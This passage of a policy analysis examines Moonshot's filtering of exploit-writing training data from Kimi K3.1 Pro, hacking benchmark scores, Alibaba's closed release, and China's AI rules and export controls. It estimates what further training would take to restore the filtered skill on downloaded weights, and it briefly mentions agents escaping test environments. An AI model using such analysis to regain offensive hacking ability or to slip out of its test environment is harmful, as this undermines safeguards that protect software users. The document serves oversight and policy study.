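Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. The two are hard to separate. The crash in the spreadsheet library is an ordinary bug, but a crash in a browser may also give an attacker a way in. Keeping fixes for such crashes still teaches the model to recognise the flaws, but filtering them out may make it worse at writing secure code. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to reduce the risk without harming general programming, and acknowledges that K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws.

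K3.1 Pro scored 75.5% on DeepSWE v1.1 in Moonshot's table, compared with 66.9% for GLM-5.3, so the filtering didn't prevent strong results in ordinary programming. Only the unfiltered version's coding scores would show whether the filtering reduced performance.

### How much the filtering reduced

On xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, figures that Metro Libre describes as shares of problems solved. The table combines them with the hacking scores that IT之家 reproduces. ExploitBench is the browser test that the government institutes used, and ExploitGym is another exploit-writing test.

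| Model | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 85.7% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% | 42.4% |

The four scores on Moonshot's internal test match 19, 18, 17 and 12 problems solved out of 21, and four unrelated percentages would almost never all fit a 21-problem test by chance. If the test does have 21 problems and each model had one try at each, the filtered version solved only two fewer than the unfiltered one. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, about a quarter of the time.

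The reduction is modest even if it is real. The filtering would have cut the model's odds of solving a problem by a factor of 2.2, whereas the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on CAISI's general ability scale is a factor of about 14.

The effect of the filtering also has to be weighed against how fast the models are improving. In July, UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench. Three months later, Moonshot reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, with the filtering in place. Part of the jump may come from the test set-up, since the testers differ and Japan's institute showed how much the harness can change a Chinese model's score on this benchmark, but a rise of more than 40 points is hard to explain by set-up alone.

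By its own figures, Moonshot kept its promise, because K3.1 Pro scored below all three closed US models on ExploitBench. But it scored 20 points above GLM-5.3, the other open-weight model with a score. An attacker who wants to avoid the filters on closed models would choose among downloadable models, and may find K3.1 Pro considerably better than the others.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the comparison by the day after the launch, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as promised, so outsiders can now test the finished model. They would also need the unfiltered version to check what the filtering achieved, and Moonshot describes that version only as a point of comparison.

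### What further training could restore

Filtering can remain more effective than refusal training after the weights are published, because the model has less of the skill to begin with. To add the skill, someone who downloads K3.1 Pro has to do the training that Moonshot left out, which takes suitable tasks, computing power and time.

How long the filtering protects against misuse depends on what the model has already learned. IT之家 reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 with a large round of further reinforcement learning. If the filtering covered only the later stages, K3.1 Pro still has whatever K3 learned about security from general pre-training.

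K3.1 Pro's remaining skill would also help. Reinforcement learning needs groups of attempts in which some succeed and some fail. On a problem a model solves half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight are mixed, but on one it solves 1% of the time, only about 8% are. A model that already solves most of a hard exploit test would have plenty of problems to learn from. Training might therefore restore the lost practice fairly quickly, though problems the model never solves would stay difficult.

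The model's size is a bigger obstacle. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the running calculations that adjust them. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore need about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training a small addition to the model and leaving its weights unchanged takes much less memory. Few criminals could manage even that, but a government or a large company could, and any group that succeeded could share the result.

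Many attackers wouldn't bother, because they could use another model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved slightly more of Moonshot's problems than K3.1 Pro did, and DeepSeek has announced no comparable filtering for that model. Filtering by one lab does the most good when its model would otherwise be the best one available to download. The benefit shrinks as other open models catch up, unless their developers filter too.

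The filtering may also cost defenders something, because finding flaws in their own software takes some of the skills it is meant to reduce.

### Alibaba keeps its flagship closed

Alibaba took a different course with Qwen4-Max in November and withheld the weights. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times says Alibaba also introduced "upgraded security measures" after a series of incidents had raised concerns about open-weight models, and that Tencent and Moonshot had made similar moves. The report doesn't describe the measures for Qwen4-Max or Tencent's Hunyuan 4, so it gives no basis for judging how strong they are.

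Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is at least easy to verify. It also lets the company add a filter after launch, suspend an account that seems to be attacking someone, or withdraw the model, options that Moonshot has given up. How much safer this makes Qwen4-Max depends on whether Alibaba monitors its customers' agents and acts on what it finds.

Tencent published Hunyuan 4's weights on 20 November. Downloaded copies would lack any protections built into Tencent's own service but would keep any changes made through training, at least until someone retrained the model.

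Safety may not be Alibaba's main reason for keeping its flagship model closed. A closed model also brings in customers who would otherwise run the weights themselves, and Alibaba promised at the launch to make smaller versions available soon.

### Rules that already bind, and rules in draft

Chinese AI rules are often discussed as if they were one system, but some are law, some are drafts and some are advice. These are the main ones that bear on agents:

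| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI services, 2023 | Binding | Personal data, accuracy and intellectual property |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | Binding since January 2026 | Ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight, in general terms |
| Registration of technology exports | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Who receives listed technology, and for what purpose |
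| Revised export catalogue | Draft of 16 October 2026 | Bans and licences for 40 technologies |
| Standard on the security of agent applications | Planned in 2026; mandatory once issued | Basic security requirements |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance, second version 2025 | Risks and suggested precautions |
| Industry alliance's safety commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Testing, data security and transparency |

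The two older sets of rules were written mainly for chatbots and generated media. *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (Singh, 2025) describes duties to protect personal data, keep information accurate and label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An agent could comply with all of these duties and still cause harm, for example by deleting a customer's database.

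The amended Cybersecurity Law is broader but less specific. People's Daily Online's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes provisions to strengthen risk monitoring and safety regulation, support AI research, and raise fines for breaking the law. Legislators adopted the amendment a few days later. Such provisions give regulators a basis for action but don't specify which tests an agent must pass.

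The planned standard could fill that gap. 国家标准委 (2026), China's standards authority, listed "Basic security requirements for agent applications" first among 29 mandatory standards to be written or revised. It told the responsible departments to organise drafting, consultation and technical review. Until that work is finished, the standard imposes nothing on Moonshot or Alibaba. Its value for long coding runs will depend on details such as whether it requires limits on an agent's permissions or records of its actions.

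### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would also ban exports of agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure.

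The commerce ministry gave safety reasons for the proposed export controls on AI technology. It warned that AI able to write and alter malicious code on its own could attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that such technology could reach non-state groups, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports. US and British institutes have the same worries about Chinese models.

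Other parts of the draft have more to do with protecting Chinese technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts the controls on large models among those aimed mainly at intellectual property. Exporters would need a licence for a model's core technology if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
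- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

None of the three criteria measures how dangerous a model is, and the last could subject a model to controls because it is unusually safe. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first limit, so the parameter limit matters most for now. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and K3.1 Pro all exceed it. GLM-5.3 is skilled at writing exploits but falls well below the limit, with about 744 billion parameters, though its rankings might still subject it to controls.

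The exemptions are broad. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) explains that access through an API, a website or a software service would not count as exporting the model, but installing restricted technology on machines abroad would. Open-source projects would get automatic licences and could go ahead once registered, and the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A hacker abroad could therefore still use a Chinese model through an API or download an open one.

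The effect on general coding models depends on whether officials treat those that can write exploits as malware technology. Models like GLM-5.3 would be unaffected if officials applied the term only to specialised tools. A broader definition could ban the export of almost any strong coding model, which would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's promise to support open source.

The registration requirement took effect immediately, before the list was final. Exporters must give the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster, quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax said its registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.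 Because approval came so quickly and covered some unreleased models, the process looks more like record-keeping than a check on what each model can do.

The draft may still change how labs release models. ChinaTalk points out that labs have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, since it won't cover technology that is already public. The rule could also lead labs to sell access to large models instead of publishing them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, all far above the limit. Selling access to such a model from China would avoid the licensing question and let Alibaba withdraw the model.

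### Promises that nobody enforces

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, warns of misuse and loss of control and recommends precautions. Companies can use it to design their own checks, but it carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for risks and to be more open about them, but these commitments also carry no penalties. Such promises do little for customers when a lab publishes no test results, as with GLM-5.2.

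Defenders of the Chinese labs can reply that US labs have loosened their own safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities require extra safeguards. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Moonshot's limit on K3.1 Pro is similar in that a competitor's release can change what the company considers acceptable.

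The reply is fair, and the summer's US incidents show that a written policy doesn't keep an agent inside its test environment. But OpenAI also set conditions for relaxing its requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders can compare those conditions with what OpenAI later does. Moonshot's one-sentence aim gives them much less to check, and Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.2.

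Some US companies also get low grades for safety. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received some form of D, as did Meta and xAI, and no company did better than a C+.
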